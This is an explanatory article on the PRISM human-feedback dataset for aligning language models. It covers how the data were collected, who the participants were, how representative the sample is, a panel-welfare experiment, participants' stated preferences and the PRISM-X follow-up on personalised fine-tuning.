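# The PRISM alignment dataset: how it was designed and collected

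## What PRISM is and what its files contain

PRISM is a public dataset of human feedback on AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries about themselves and about how AI should behave. Of these people, 1,396 then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and scored the responses. Each score is linked to the survey answers of the person who gave it. The researchers knew of no earlier dataset that linked live ratings to a detailed survey.

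### How ratings shape a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a vast stock of writing. The result is fluent but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so the developer trains it further on preference data: records of which responses people liked better, or how much they liked them. This second round is preference fine-tuning. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any response a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to choices:

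P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. People pick A half the time when the rewards are equal, and about 73% of the time when r_A is one point higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, then adjusts the language model until it tends to produce responses with high rewards. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but still learn from the same kind of data.

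The formula has no term for the person who made the choice. Suppose half the raters want a chatbot to take a side on abortion and the other half want it to stay neutral. The reward model then learns to score the two kinds of response about equally, and nobody can recover the two groups from the pooled data.

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM around four decisions about how to collect feedback, on what subjects, from whom and to what end. The first includes the choice between ordinal feedback, which only ranks responses, and cardinal feedback, which rates how good each one is. They steered most of the conversations towards values and controversy because, they argue, varied opinions matter more on questions such as the morality of abortion than on questions with one right answer, such as the capital of France. The last decision is whether to fit a model to each individual or to merge many people's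 preferences into one policy for everybody. A dataset that keeps each rater's feedback separate leaves both options open.

### What earlier datasets recorded

Early preference fine-tuning relied on few raters, and outsiders knew little about them. In *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans*, Kirk and Hale (2024) report that a review of 95 papers found that feedback came mostly from small groups who did not necessarily represent anyone else. The PRISM preprint, *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, compares the new dataset with five well-known studies from OpenAI (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020; Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic (Bai and colleagues, 2022; Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) and DeepMind (Glaese and colleagues, 2022).

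| Study | Contributors | With demographic data | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | not given | 21 | US 60%, UK 7%, Philippines 7%, others 27% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 40 | 19 | US 17%, Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, others 39% |
| Bai and colleagues | 28 | 28 | US 100% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 115 | US 100% |
| Glaese and colleagues | not given | 533 | UK 100% |
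| PRISM | 1,500 | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23%, others 51% |

The figure of 28 for Bai and colleagues includes only the core workers who supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All 28 lived in the United States, and none was 55 or older. The complaint about size does not apply to Glaese and colleagues, who had demographic data on 533 people, though all of them lived in Britain.

Most of these projects collected binary choices, so the data record which response a rater preferred but not by how much or why. Bai and colleagues also released no identifiers for their raters, so outside researchers could not tell whether a pattern in the choices came from the whole group or from a few prolific raters.

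Larger collections had appeared by 2023 without closing this gap. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, had released 30,000 rated comparisons, and WildChat held 570,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Neither gathered information about its users, and visitors to Chatbot Arena asked mostly about coding and other practical tasks. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote 161,000 messages and could fill in an optional survey. Only 270 did, 89% of them male, with a median age of 26. DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, was closest to PRISM in spirit and records who its raters were. Many raters judged each prepared conversation, which makes disagreement much easier to measure than in PRISM, where people chose their own topics and seldom saw the same text.

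### Who made PRISM, and when

Hannah Rose Kirk, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, led the project with supervisors Scott Hale and Bertie Vidgen. Six of the twelve authors worked in universities and six in industry. Oxford researchers led the ethics application, data collection and analysis. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared datasets and benchmarks for AI, hosted the conversations on its Dynabench platform. In MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*, the engineer Juan Ciro recalls having to rebuild basic parts of the platform to handle so many simultaneous users.

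Meta's AI division paid for the work through a Dynabench grant. Microsoft supported the computing, and Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation supported annotation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Hugging Face gave credits or research access. Participants reached the 21 models through these same six providers, so most of the companies that helped had their own products tested.

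After two rounds of piloting in October 2023, data collection ran from 22 November to 22 December. Participants came from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research, and earned £9 an hour. The task took them 70 minutes on average, longer than the 55 to 65 minutes stated on the consent form. Kirk and colleagues put the cost of the whole sample at about £14,850. A subcommittee of Oxford's Central University Research Ethics Committee approved the study. Two denial-of-service attacks, on 28 November and 1 December, cut some sessions short, but most of the people affected came back hours or days later to finish.

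Each participant first completed a survey about their experience with language models, their background and values, and how AI should behave. Their answers about AI behavior are their stated preferences. The participant then typed a prompt, scored responses from up to four models, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model, which now offered two responses at a time. The authors call the preferences shown by these scores "contextual preferences". They avoid "revealed preferences" because economists associate that term with a set of assumptions for inferring preferences from choices.

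The paper won the best paper award in the Datasets and Benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* (2024), Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues say it has "high societal value" and opens up research on disagreement in RLHF.

### The four files

The release, on GitHub and Hugging Face, consists of four files in JSON Lines format, in which every line is a complete record.

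| File | One row is | Rows | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| survey.jsonl | one participant | 1,500 | user_id |
| conversations.jsonl | one conversation | 8,011 | conversation_id, user_id |
| utterances.jsonl | one human message, one model response and its score | 68,371 | utterance_id, interaction_id, conversation_id, user_id |
| metadata.jsonl | one piece of text with its automatic flags | 106,554 | column_id, plus those of the above that apply |

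Researchers can join the four files mainly by user_id, a pseudonym that replaces the participant's Prolific number. Because it appears in every file, they can start from a single score and find the rater's age, religion or opinion of chatbots. The conversations file stores each whole exchange as a nested list of messages, along with the feedback the participant gave at the end. The utterances file splits the same exchanges into single scored responses, which makes statistical analysis easier.

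PRISM distinguishes interactions from utterances. An interaction is one human message and all the model responses to it, and the dataset has 27,172 of them. An utterance is one human message with one response and its score. The "over 68,000 human-AI interactions" that MLCommons describes are utterances in PRISM's terms.

For example, suppose a conversation has three turns. Four models respond in the first turn, and the second and third turns have two responses each, which makes 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 utterances. The conversation fills one row in the conversations file and eight in the utterances file, where the opening prompt appears four times because the file repeats it beside each response. In the metadata file it has twelve rows: three prompts, eight responses and one closing comment.

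For a conversation of T turns, the same rule gives 2T + 2 utterances. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, which would give about 8.8 utterances each, but the actual average is 68,371 / 8,011, or about 8.5. If no responses were missing, the 8,011 opening turns and 19,161 later turns would give 8,011 × 4 + 19,161 × 2 = 70,366 utterances. The file has 1,995 fewer, or about 3%, probably because the interface dropped any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds to answer, so some participants saw fewer than four responses.

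One column in the file marks the response that the participant rated highest, with ties broken at random, so each interaction should have a single winner. But the codebook lists 27,437 winners for 27,172 interactions. Some interactions must therefore have more than one, so it is safer to use the scores.

The utterances file contains 68,371 scores from 1,396 people, an average of about 49 each, and people who talked for longer contributed more. For any question about how people differ, the relevant sample size is the number of people, not the number of scores.

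### Licences, harmful content and privacy

Participants' own writing carries a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC-BY), which permits any use that credits the source. The model responses carry the non-commercial version (CC-BY-NC), and anyone using them must also follow the terms of each model's provider. The ratings are of little use without the responses they score, so in practice the non-commercial licence applies to most commercial training on the ratings.

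Kirk and colleagues ran every text through OpenAI's moderation service, an automatic classifier for hateful, sexual, violent and similar content. They write in the body of the paper that it flagged 0.06% of texts, but their table has 634 flagged texts out of 106,554, which is 0.6%. The table looks right, since its rows add up to 634. Of those texts, 454 are participants' prompts, or 1.7% of all prompts. The researchers also write that each category of harm stayed below 0.003%, yet the classifier flagged 514 texts for harassment alone, about 0.5%. They cite the 0.06% when they call PRISM less toxic than earlier datasets, so that comparison needs redoing. Even 0.6% may be too low, since the classifier is known to miss some harmful content.

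The researchers kept the flagged texts in the dataset. They had asked participants to raise controversial subjects, and they wanted others to be able to study how models respond to such prompts and how different people react when a model refuses. Users can filter the texts with the flags, and the terms of use require them to do so before training a model on the data.

Privacy is a harder problem because the conversations touch on abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships, and each one is linked to a profile with the speaker's age, ethnicity, faith and country of birth. More than twenty of the birth countries have exactly one participant. The researchers collected no names, contact details or IP addresses, asked people to keep such details out of their self-descriptions, offered a "prefer not to say" option on demographic questions, and told everyone beforehand that the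 data would become public. They also searched all the texts with a program that detects email addresses and phone numbers, which flagged 167 texts by participants and 944 model responses. A manual check found no personal information in the participants' texts, but nobody manually checked the model responses.

A search of that kind cannot detect a story that identifies the person telling it. The terms of use forbid any attempt to re-identify a participant, but they depend on users' compliance, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data, and anyone in the dataset can still ask for removal, which Kirk and colleagues promise within 30 days of confirming the person's identity. They cannot remove data from copies that others have already downloaded.

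The authors have committed to making no updates apart from such removals. Everyone who uses PRISM therefore works from practically the same data, which makes results easy to compare. But the models in it are from late 2023, and Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini had come out by the time of the conference paper. The survey becomes outdated more slowly, because people answered it before they used any of the 21 models.

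## Who took part, and how far the sample is representative

Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples in the UK and US, and smaller groups in as many other countries as they could reach. They wanted some of each of three kinds of diversity: contributors from many countries, similar shares from each region of the world, and a match to the population of a single country. A sample can have one of these without the others. For example, one person from each of 75 countries would cover much of the world without representing any of those countries, and a sample that perfectly matched the British population would include nobody living elsewhere.

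### Recruitment through Prolific

All participants were recruited through Prolific. They had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born, a rule the researchers added to keep expatriates from skewing the sample. According to Kirk and colleagues' recruitment table, about 100,600 workers met both requirements, but they were unevenly spread across countries, with 36% in the US and another third in the UK. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa.

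The researchers ran 33 separate studies, each with its own places for participants, and divided the places between regions because an open call would have brought in mostly Americans and Britons. No country outside the UK and US had more than 100 places open. Twenty-five of the studies balanced men and women. In some of the others, the pool was so small that balancing by gender would have put participants' privacy at risk.

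These quotas gave the sample a very different mix of countries from the pool of eligible workers. In New Zealand, 77 of 389 eligible workers took part (about one in five), compared with 7 of 3,284 in Portugal (about one in 470).

The recruitment table lists 33 studies, including those for the UK and US, which supplied 727 of the 1,500 participants. Later papers have misread the number 33. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the participants, places all 33 studies outside the UK and US. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the participants as workers from "33 underrepresented countries". One of the studies covered all of Asia except Israel, and the residence figures suggest that its 18 participants all lived in Japan or South Korea.

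### What "75 countries" counts

Participants were born in 74 named countries and lived in 37. The reported totals, 75 countries of birth and 38 of residence, are each one too high because the researchers counted "prefer not to say" as a country.

Of the 74 countries, 23 have one participant each, including Brazil, Colombia, Kenya and Malaysia. Another 23 have between two and nine. Eight countries account for more than two thirds of the sample: the US, the UK, South Africa, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Canada.

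Many of the 74 birth countries are in the sample largely by accident. The survey asked people where they were born and where they lived, and about 12% named two different countries, although the screen should have excluded them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some Prolific records were outdated or wrong, and they kept these people in the sample. No participant reported living in 40 of the birth countries, and only 109 participants were born in those 40 combined. Nigeria is the largest case, with 19 participants born there and none living there. The views of people who have emigrated are useful, but they may not reliably show what people in Nigeria want from a chatbot.

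The balance between regions came out uneven too.

| Region of birth | Participants | Share | Largest birth countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 22.5% | |
| Europe without the UK | 313 | 20.9% | Spain 19; five countries with 17 each |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 19.5% | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | 9.7% | Mexico 69, Chile 63 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | 8.6% | Australia 65, New Zealand 64 |
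| Africa | 118 | 7.9% | South Africa 91, Nigeria 19 |
| Asia without the Middle East | 60 | 4.0% | India, Japan and South Korea 9 each |
| Canada | 50 | 3.3% | |
| Middle East | 50 | 3.3% | Israel 47 |

One more participant was born in Tonga, and three did not name a country. Europe, excluding the UK, has five times as many participants as Asia. In most regions, the majority of participants were born in one or two countries. Israel accounts for 94% of the Middle East group, and Mexico and Chile together account for 90% of the Latin American group. Comparing the Middle East with Africa in PRISM therefore mostly means comparing people born in Israel with people born in South Africa.

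Participants' personal characteristics are skewed the same way. Of all participants, 64.6% are White and 58.6% have a university degree. Half are under 35, and only 7% are 65 or older. Half have no religion. The sample includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus, although each religion has over a billion followers. About 99% of the text is in English, and 59% of participants are native English speakers. More than three quarters had already used a language model directly.

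The ethnicity figures involve some judgement. Participants described their ethnicity in their own words, giving 264 different answers, which the researchers first sorted with GPT-4 Turbo. The model classified people who had written "american" as White, so two of the researchers checked every category by hand. They agreed on 94% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated, and attribute part of the skew to the two national samples, which users of the dataset can remove or shrink. Doing so only partly corrects the Western skew, because 57% of the 870 participants born outside the UK and US were born elsewhere in Europe or in Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

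Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses PRISM participants' answers, calls the sample more representative than many in alignment research but notes its thin coverage of the Global South. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, says PRISM leans heavily towards the West and has too few people per country to train country-specific versions of a model. PLURAL has about 18,000 rows of data each for India and Brazil, while PRISM has nine participants born in India, one born in Brazil and none who reported living in either country.

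*PLURAL* also repeats a criticism that PRISM lacks diversity of values, citing the team behind another dataset, Community Alignment. That team's paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), however, calls PRISM "the most diverse open-source preference dataset" and credits it with a demographically balanced group of raters. It instead criticizes the model responses that the raters had to choose from as too uniform.

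### Matching the UK and US samples to the census

Prolific could supply samples matched to a national census only for the UK and the US. Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places in each country, which they describe as the minimum for a statistical guarantee of representativeness. A sample of that size does not guarantee representativeness, because Prolific workers are volunteers who signed up for paid surveys, and recruiting more of them does not make the sample a random draw from the public.

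Prolific matched each sample on age, gender and ethnicity separately. For example, if a country is half female and 10% Asian, a sample of 300 with 150 women and 30 Asian people passes both checks, even if all 30 Asian people are men. Prolific also gives a group's unfilled places to other groups when that group is slow to fill, as often happens with the over-65s.

The denial-of-service attacks made both samples larger than planned. Participants who lost their connection also lost their places when the time limit ran out, and Prolific gave those places to other people of the same demographic type. When the original participants returned, the researchers paid everyone and kept everyone in the samples.

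The researchers compared the samples with the 2021 census of England and Wales and with 2022 figures from the US Census Bureau. They excluded people who had withheld demographic details, non-binary people, whom the census tables do not record, and anyone outside the balanced subset, which has equal numbers of each conversation type. They then sorted the remaining participants by each combination of six age bands, five ethnic groups and two genders. That makes 60 cells, or about five people per cell in a sample of 300.

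The UK sample was fairly close to the census. The US sample had too many White and middle-aged people and too few in the "Other" group, which is over 91% Hispanic in the census. To correct this, the researchers resampled, drawing from each demographic cell the number of people needed to match the census in a sample of 300. Where a cell had too few people, they took everyone in it. Resampling could not fix every cell, because matching the census would have required 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and the original sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

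| Stage | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Places opened | 300 | 300 |
| Participants accepted | 341 | 386 |
| Eligible for comparison with the census | 283 | 297 |
| Left after resampling | 243 | 230 |

The recruitment table correctly lists 341 accepted participants for the UK and 386 for the US, which is consistent with the residence figures. The appendix on this procedure swaps the two numbers.

Even after resampling, some groups are off by up to about 7 percentage points, or roughly 16 people. The UK sample has too few people over 65, and the US sample has too many White people and too few in the "Other" group. Resampling also shrinks the sample, which makes it less reliable on characteristics the researchers did not match, such as income, education and politics. Even a random sample of 230 people would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way on an evenly split question.

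"Census-representative" therefore means only that the sample has roughly the right mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups among people who do paid online studies. That is still more than the early feedback datasets offered. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used a larger sample of 23,404 people in the UK and US and also took account of their party politics, but it too recruited through Prolific.

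### Does it matter who chooses?

This effort is worthwhile only if a different group of raters would have changed the outcome for users. Kirk and colleagues say the ideal test would train separate models on feedback from separate groups, then measure how well each model suits everyone else. That was beyond the scope of their project, so they approximated this test by letting small panels of participants choose one of the 21 existing models and calculating how the rest of the population would fare if it had to use that model.

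The researchers drew panels at random from the US sample. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, and others had 100 people from a single group, either men, White people, or people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model with the highest average score among its members. The researchers then worked out the result of that choice for the whole US sample and for three groups within it: people who are not male, people who are not White, and people under 45. They repeated this many times to get a spread of outcomes for each type of panel.

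They measured welfare, meaning how well the chosen model suits a population, in two ways. The first is the average rating:

MeanRating(P, m) = (1/n) × Σ r_j(m)

Here m is the model, the sum runs over the n people in population P who saw it, and r_j(m) is the average score, from 1 to 100, that person j gave it in opening turns. The other measure, MeanChoice, replaces r_j(m) with the share of those turns in which j scored the model highest. Someone who saw a model in three opening turns and scored it highest in one contributes 1/3. MeanChoice depends only on how each person ranked the models, so it doesn't require a score of 70 to mean the same thing to everyone, as MeanRating does.

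Smaller panels more often picked a model that suited the population badly. Panels of 100 men did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of 100. Kirk and colleagues compare panels by first-order stochastic dominance, a strict standard under which the better type of panel is at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare. Drawing a panel from only one group tended to lower the welfare of people outside that group.

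The all-White panels appeared to do better than mixed panels for the US population on average, yet they left non-White people worse off. Both can happen at once. For example, if 70 people each gain two points and 30 people each lose three, the average rises by half a point. A developer who watched only the average would prefer the all-White panel and would not notice that non-White people were worse off.

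Even the best US model by MeanChoice reached only 45%, which means that a participant who saw it beside three other randomly chosen models had a 45% chance of scoring it highest. Chance alone would give 25%. Against all 20 other models at once, the figure could only be lower. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy a whole population. That seems right, but the 45% is weak evidence that people differ from one another. The same person may prefer one model for a recipe and another for an argument about immigration, so even a population with identical tastes might not give any model a majority.

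The UK sample gave similar results, as did a version that filled in estimated scores for models people had never seen. But the subgroups are small, so some of the differences may be noise, especially in the all-White result. The groups may also have talked about different things. If men asked more often about politics, a male panel would favour a model that is good at politics, even if men and women judged every response alike. Kirk and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate the effect of topic from differences in how groups judge responses.

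Newer studies have come closer to the ideal test. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The pattern held across seven model architectures. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) also controlled for topic. It trained pairs of identical models on the same questions and candidate responses, and changed only the political mix of the raters. The paired models drifted apart in all three model families, although individual answers did not always move in the raters' political direction. So the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour even when the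 topics are the same. These results do not measure how much better or worse off the eventual users are, which was the question behind PRISM's experiment.

### Participation as justice, and why it stays thin

Kirk and colleagues also have a moral reason for recruiting widely. Most people whose words train a language model never agreed to it, because developers gathered their writing from the internet. PRISM's participants gave their opinions with consent and for pay. The researchers call this "participation as justice", the idea that the people a technology affects should help design it. Kirk and Hale add a practical argument in their article for the Oxford Internet Institute, where Hale says that "having more people at the table" leads to better technology.

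The authors concede that participation in PRISM "remains thin" because contributors gain no power over the models that companies deploy and usually no share of the profits. Contributors could only react to products that already existed. The authors also admit that PRISM has not escaped the "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker". Its participants are comfortable online, chose this task from a list of paid ones, and may have different motives from ordinary users. The consent form also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone.

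The concession is fair, because no participant ever chose a model for others to use. In the welfare experiment, a panel picks the model that everyone else must use, but only in the analysis. The more modest claim that participants were treated decently as workers still holds. The authors call this "participation as work", and some participants wrote to the researchers to say that they had enjoyed the task or learned from it.

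Kirk and colleagues argue that real participation takes "being asked and being heard". They could ask people for their views, but being heard depends on developers using the results. Kirk and Hale reported in 2024 that a Microsoft research programme was supporting work to fine-tune models on the results. The companies that run the widely used chatbots have no obligation to do the same, and the non-commercial licence on the model responses gives them another reason not to.

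## What participants said they wanted from AI

Kirk and colleagues built a profile of each participant from the survey so they could compare what people say they want from AI in general with what they rate highly in a particular conversation. They opened the survey with a short primer on language models and asked participants not to let a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers later read 100 participants' texts and found none that looked machine-written.

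### Experience with AI

Most participants (61%) called themselves somewhat familiar with language models, while 28% said they were very familiar and 10% not familiar at all. About 84% had used one, either directly or inside another product, and only these 1,253 people were asked how often and why. Daily use was still rare in late 2023, at 7% of the whole sample. Nearly half of the users had used a model to check facts or get an overview of a topic, 37% for work, and 8% for relationship advice. The codebook's count for each of these uses is 247 too high because it includes the people who were not asked the question.

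### The system string

A system string is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to write one for an imagined model, in two to five sentences. They asked participants to describe the traits the AI should show "no matter what task you ask it to perform", and allowed them to add behaviour they did not want. Participants who thought the AI should act differently in different settings, such as professional help and storytelling, were asked to explain how. The researchers also call these texts constitutions, a term Anthropic had used for the written principles it trains its models to follow.

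The answers average 46 words. "Factual" is the most common adjective, with 221 uses, followed by "accurate" with 113 and "human" with 106. These counts show what people wrote about but not their opinions on it. For example, some wanted a model that sounds human, while others wanted one that never pretends to be human.

"Factual" may be prominent partly because of the order of the survey questions. The paper describes the system string before the sliders on specific traits, but the codebook lists the sliders first. If participants followed the codebook's order, they read a statement about "factual and informative responses" just before writing their system strings.

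### Eight sliders

For the structured part, participants rated eight statements that began "It is important that an AI language model...". They rated each one by moving a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100, which participants did not see. Each participant saw the statements in a random order.

| Attribute | How the statement continued | Mean | Standard deviation |
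|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | responses are helpful and relevant to my requests | 89.4 | 14.4 |
| Factuality | responses are factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| Fluency | responses are well-written and coherent | 86.7 | 16.3 |
| Safety | responses are safe and do not risk harm | 80.2 | 25.2 |
| Diversity | summarises multiple viewpoints or worldviews | 75.7 | 20.0 |
| Creativity | responses are creative and inspiring | 69.6 | 22.1 |
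| Personalisation | learns from our conversations and feels personalised | 67.9 | 24.6 |
| Values | reflects my values or cultural perspectives | 54.3 | 26.3 |

Almost all participants wanted a chatbot's responses to be helpful, factual and well written. They disagreed far more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values. Their scores on that question formed a rough bell curve around the middle of the scale, with about two thirds between 28 and 81.

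On average, participants barely agreed that an AI should reflect their own values, which is awkward for a project that steered most of its conversations towards values and controversy. But a low score can mean several things. In a box for other wishes, which 332 people used, some asked for a model with "no political or cultural bias", and one wanted a model that "Challenges my biased views". Others wanted a particular outlook. One asked for sensitivity to indigenous views and another for Western cultural norms.

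Participants can give this statement a low rating and still care about PRISM's subject. Someone who wants a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, for example, has a firm view about how it should handle the topic. The low average is evidence against the assumption that people are best served by a model that agrees with them, and a developer who tailored every answer to the user's values would be ignoring what many users asked for. The statement also combines two wishes, so a person who wants local examples but no political agreement has to rate both with one number.

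Participants rated safety highly on average, but their ratings varied nearly as much as those for values. Some of the written comments help explain this variation, since several participants regarded existing safety measures as censorship.

### Self-description and demographics

In the other free-text question, participants described their "values, core beliefs, guiding principles in life", or anything else that mattered to them, again in two to five sentences. The prompt suggested thinking of values they would teach their children or qualities they look for in friends. Participants often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. Kirk and colleagues wanted people to be able to say what matters about them without relying on demographic labels alone.

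The survey also collected standard demographics, including age, gender, education, employment and marital status. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list covers how people in dozens of countries identify themselves. Statistical analysis needs larger groups, so the researchers later sorted these answers, including 137 different descriptions of religion, into categories and checked them by hand.

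Some answers were hard to categorize. The researchers generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, although a person can belong to a religion culturally and still be an atheist. When someone gave a nationality instead of an ethnicity, the researchers checked the person's Prolific record for an ethnicity and entered "prefer not to say" if they found none. That category can therefore include people who answered the question. The released file keeps the original wording next to the categories, so other researchers can group the answers differently.

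### The same attributes after each conversation

At the end of every conversation, participants rated the response they had scored highest in the opening turn on seven of the eight attributes. The researchers dropped personalisation because none of the models was personalised. Participants first rated how well the response had performed on each attribute, from "Performed very poorly" to "Performed very well", and then how much each attribute had mattered in choosing that response over the others, from "Very unimportant" to "Very important". They could mark any attribute as not applicable.

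Safety shows why the two ratings differ. Its average rating was 80.2 in the survey, 85.1 for performance and 72.1 as a reason for the choice. If all four responses seem harmless, even a participant who values safety highly has to choose between them for other reasons. Kirk and colleagues found that for most attributes, people who rated a response highly also said the attribute had influenced their choice. This link was much weaker for safety.

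Only values scored higher as a reason for a choice than in the survey, rising from 54.3 to 66.9 and overtaking diversity and creativity. The other six attributes each scored between 4 and 10 points lower. People may care more about values when they are discussing something that involves them. However, the two averages cover different cases, because participants could mark values as not applicable after a conversation but not in the survey.

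### Why the survey predicts so little

Kirk and colleagues checked whether individuals were consistent by comparing each person's survey answers with their average ratings across conversations. The correlations were weak. For example, someone who stressed creativity in the survey was not much more likely than others to give creativity as a reason for choosing a response.

The researchers suggest several explanations. People may struggle to say what they want in the abstract, or may give the answer they think a researcher wants. All the models may have failed on something a participant cared about, so it could not affect their choice. The topic may have made an attribute irrelevant, as safety usually is to a question about pasta. Participants may also have chosen a response because it seemed likely to lead to a livelier conversation, even if they would not want that model in general.

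It seems unlikely that every model fell short on safety, since the chosen responses averaged 85.1. Irrelevant topics probably explain part of the gap, since at least one performance rating is missing in 23% of conversations. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would give high scores throughout, and the scores for helpfulness, factuality and fluency are high. High scores weaken a correlation whatever their cause, because when nearly everyone puts helpfulness close to 90, the survey answers differ too little between people to predict much.

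That cannot be the problem with the question about values, because the answers cover the whole scale. The most likely cause seems to be that the question is too vague. Someone may want a model to share their values when they ask about raising children but stay neutral when they ask about an election, and a single slider cannot record both preferences.

The ratings given after a conversation have weaknesses too. They record why participants said they chose a response, which may differ from what drove the choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which reanalyses PRISM, also points out that the questions were about the opening response, but participants answered them after the full conversation. The scores participants gave to responses would be a stricter test of whether the survey predicts their preferences. Those scores had a median range of 52 points within a conversation,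 so participants had clear favourites for a survey to predict.

*Drift* (2025), which presents a method for personalising a model, uses PRISM only for a qualitative comparison. The paper's reasons are that a participant's profile may not match the preferences behind their ratings, and that each participant supplied too little data to build a dependable individual reward model.

### PRISM-X: asking the same people again

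In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants to judge models made for them. They published the results in May 2026 as *PRISM-X*. Their count of 52 countries of birth again includes "prefer not to say".

Among these 530 people, daily users of AI had risen in the meantime from 5% to 32%, and those who had never used a language model had fallen from 19% to 2%. Their preferences about AI seemed to have changed much less. When shown the system string they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

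Still, 46.8% edited the text when invited to. They changed 121 characters on average, which is a lot given that the average system string in the original survey was about 260 characters, though Kirk and colleagues call the edits small. Some edits only fixed spelling or grammar, while others added exceptions or replaced a rule. The 92% figure also probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because it is easier to agree with one's own earlier words than to come up with them again. A wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

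Each participant then compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with no further training.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model that received a description of the participant before the conversation. Some participants got a version with only demographic details, and others got one that added a summary, written by GPT-4o, of their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. Half of these models were the 8B version and half the larger 70B version.
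- **Pooled:** the base model after fine-tuning on everybody's PRISM ratings together.
- **Personalised:** the base model after fine-tuning on the same ratings, with a record of who gave each one.

The researchers trained the last two with direct preference optimisation, one of the methods that need no reward model. For the personalised model, the calculation starts with a margin for each pair of responses:

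M(u) = β × [log(π(y₁|x,u) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x,u) / π₀(y₂|x))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the response that person u preferred and y₂ the other one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under the base model. The margin is positive when training has raised the preferred response more than its rival, and β controls how far the model may move from where it began. Training then minimises this quantity:

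Loss = −α log σ(M(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(M(u₀))

The function σ turns a margin into a probability between 0 and 1, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does with rewards. The symbol u₀ stands for an unknown user, and α sets how much weight goes to the individual versus people in general. The pooled model uses the same calculation without u.

The personalised model represents each person as ten learned vectors placed before the prompt. It builds these vectors by mixing components that all participants share, and it uses no survey answers. The experiment therefore compares representing a person by a written description with representing them by vectors learned from their ratings.

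Participants held four conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and, as a new addition, their emotional wellbeing. In each one they typed a prompt, saw responses from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share picked as favourite after one response | Rating compared with base |
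|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

### What the profile added

Models prompted with a description of the participant did worse than those with no personalisation at all, in large part because their responses were shorter. The prompted models' first responses averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the base model and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

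The kind of description also seems to matter, although the researchers call the differences between the prompted versions minimal. Models given only demographics had an average rating of 52, while those also given a summary of what the person had said and rated averaged 59. The personalised model averaged 65, which puts the base model at about 59 too. On these figures, demographics alone lowered ratings, and adding the summary brought them back to roughly the base model's level. Both results apply to fairly small models with unoptimised prompts, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

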